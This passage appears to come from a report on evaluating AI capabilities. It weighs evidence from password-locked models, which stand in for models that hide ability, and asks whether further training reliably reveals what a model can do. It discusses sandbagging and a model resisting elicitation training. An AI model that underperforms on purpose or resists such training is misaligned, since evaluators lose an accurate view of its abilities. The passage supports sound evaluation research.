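The tests with known answers may make training look more reliable at revealing hidden ability than it is. A password lock can work like a simple switch, but a real model's underperformance might depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do the hidden task especially well, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

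Their experiments with very small models support this concern. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. Those numbers were still small, but nobody knows how they compare with the number needed to unlock an ability that a model hides without a password.

A low score after further training is stronger evidence of limited planning ability than a low score from prompting alone. But it supports an upper bound on that ability only if the training was good enough and the model did not resist it.
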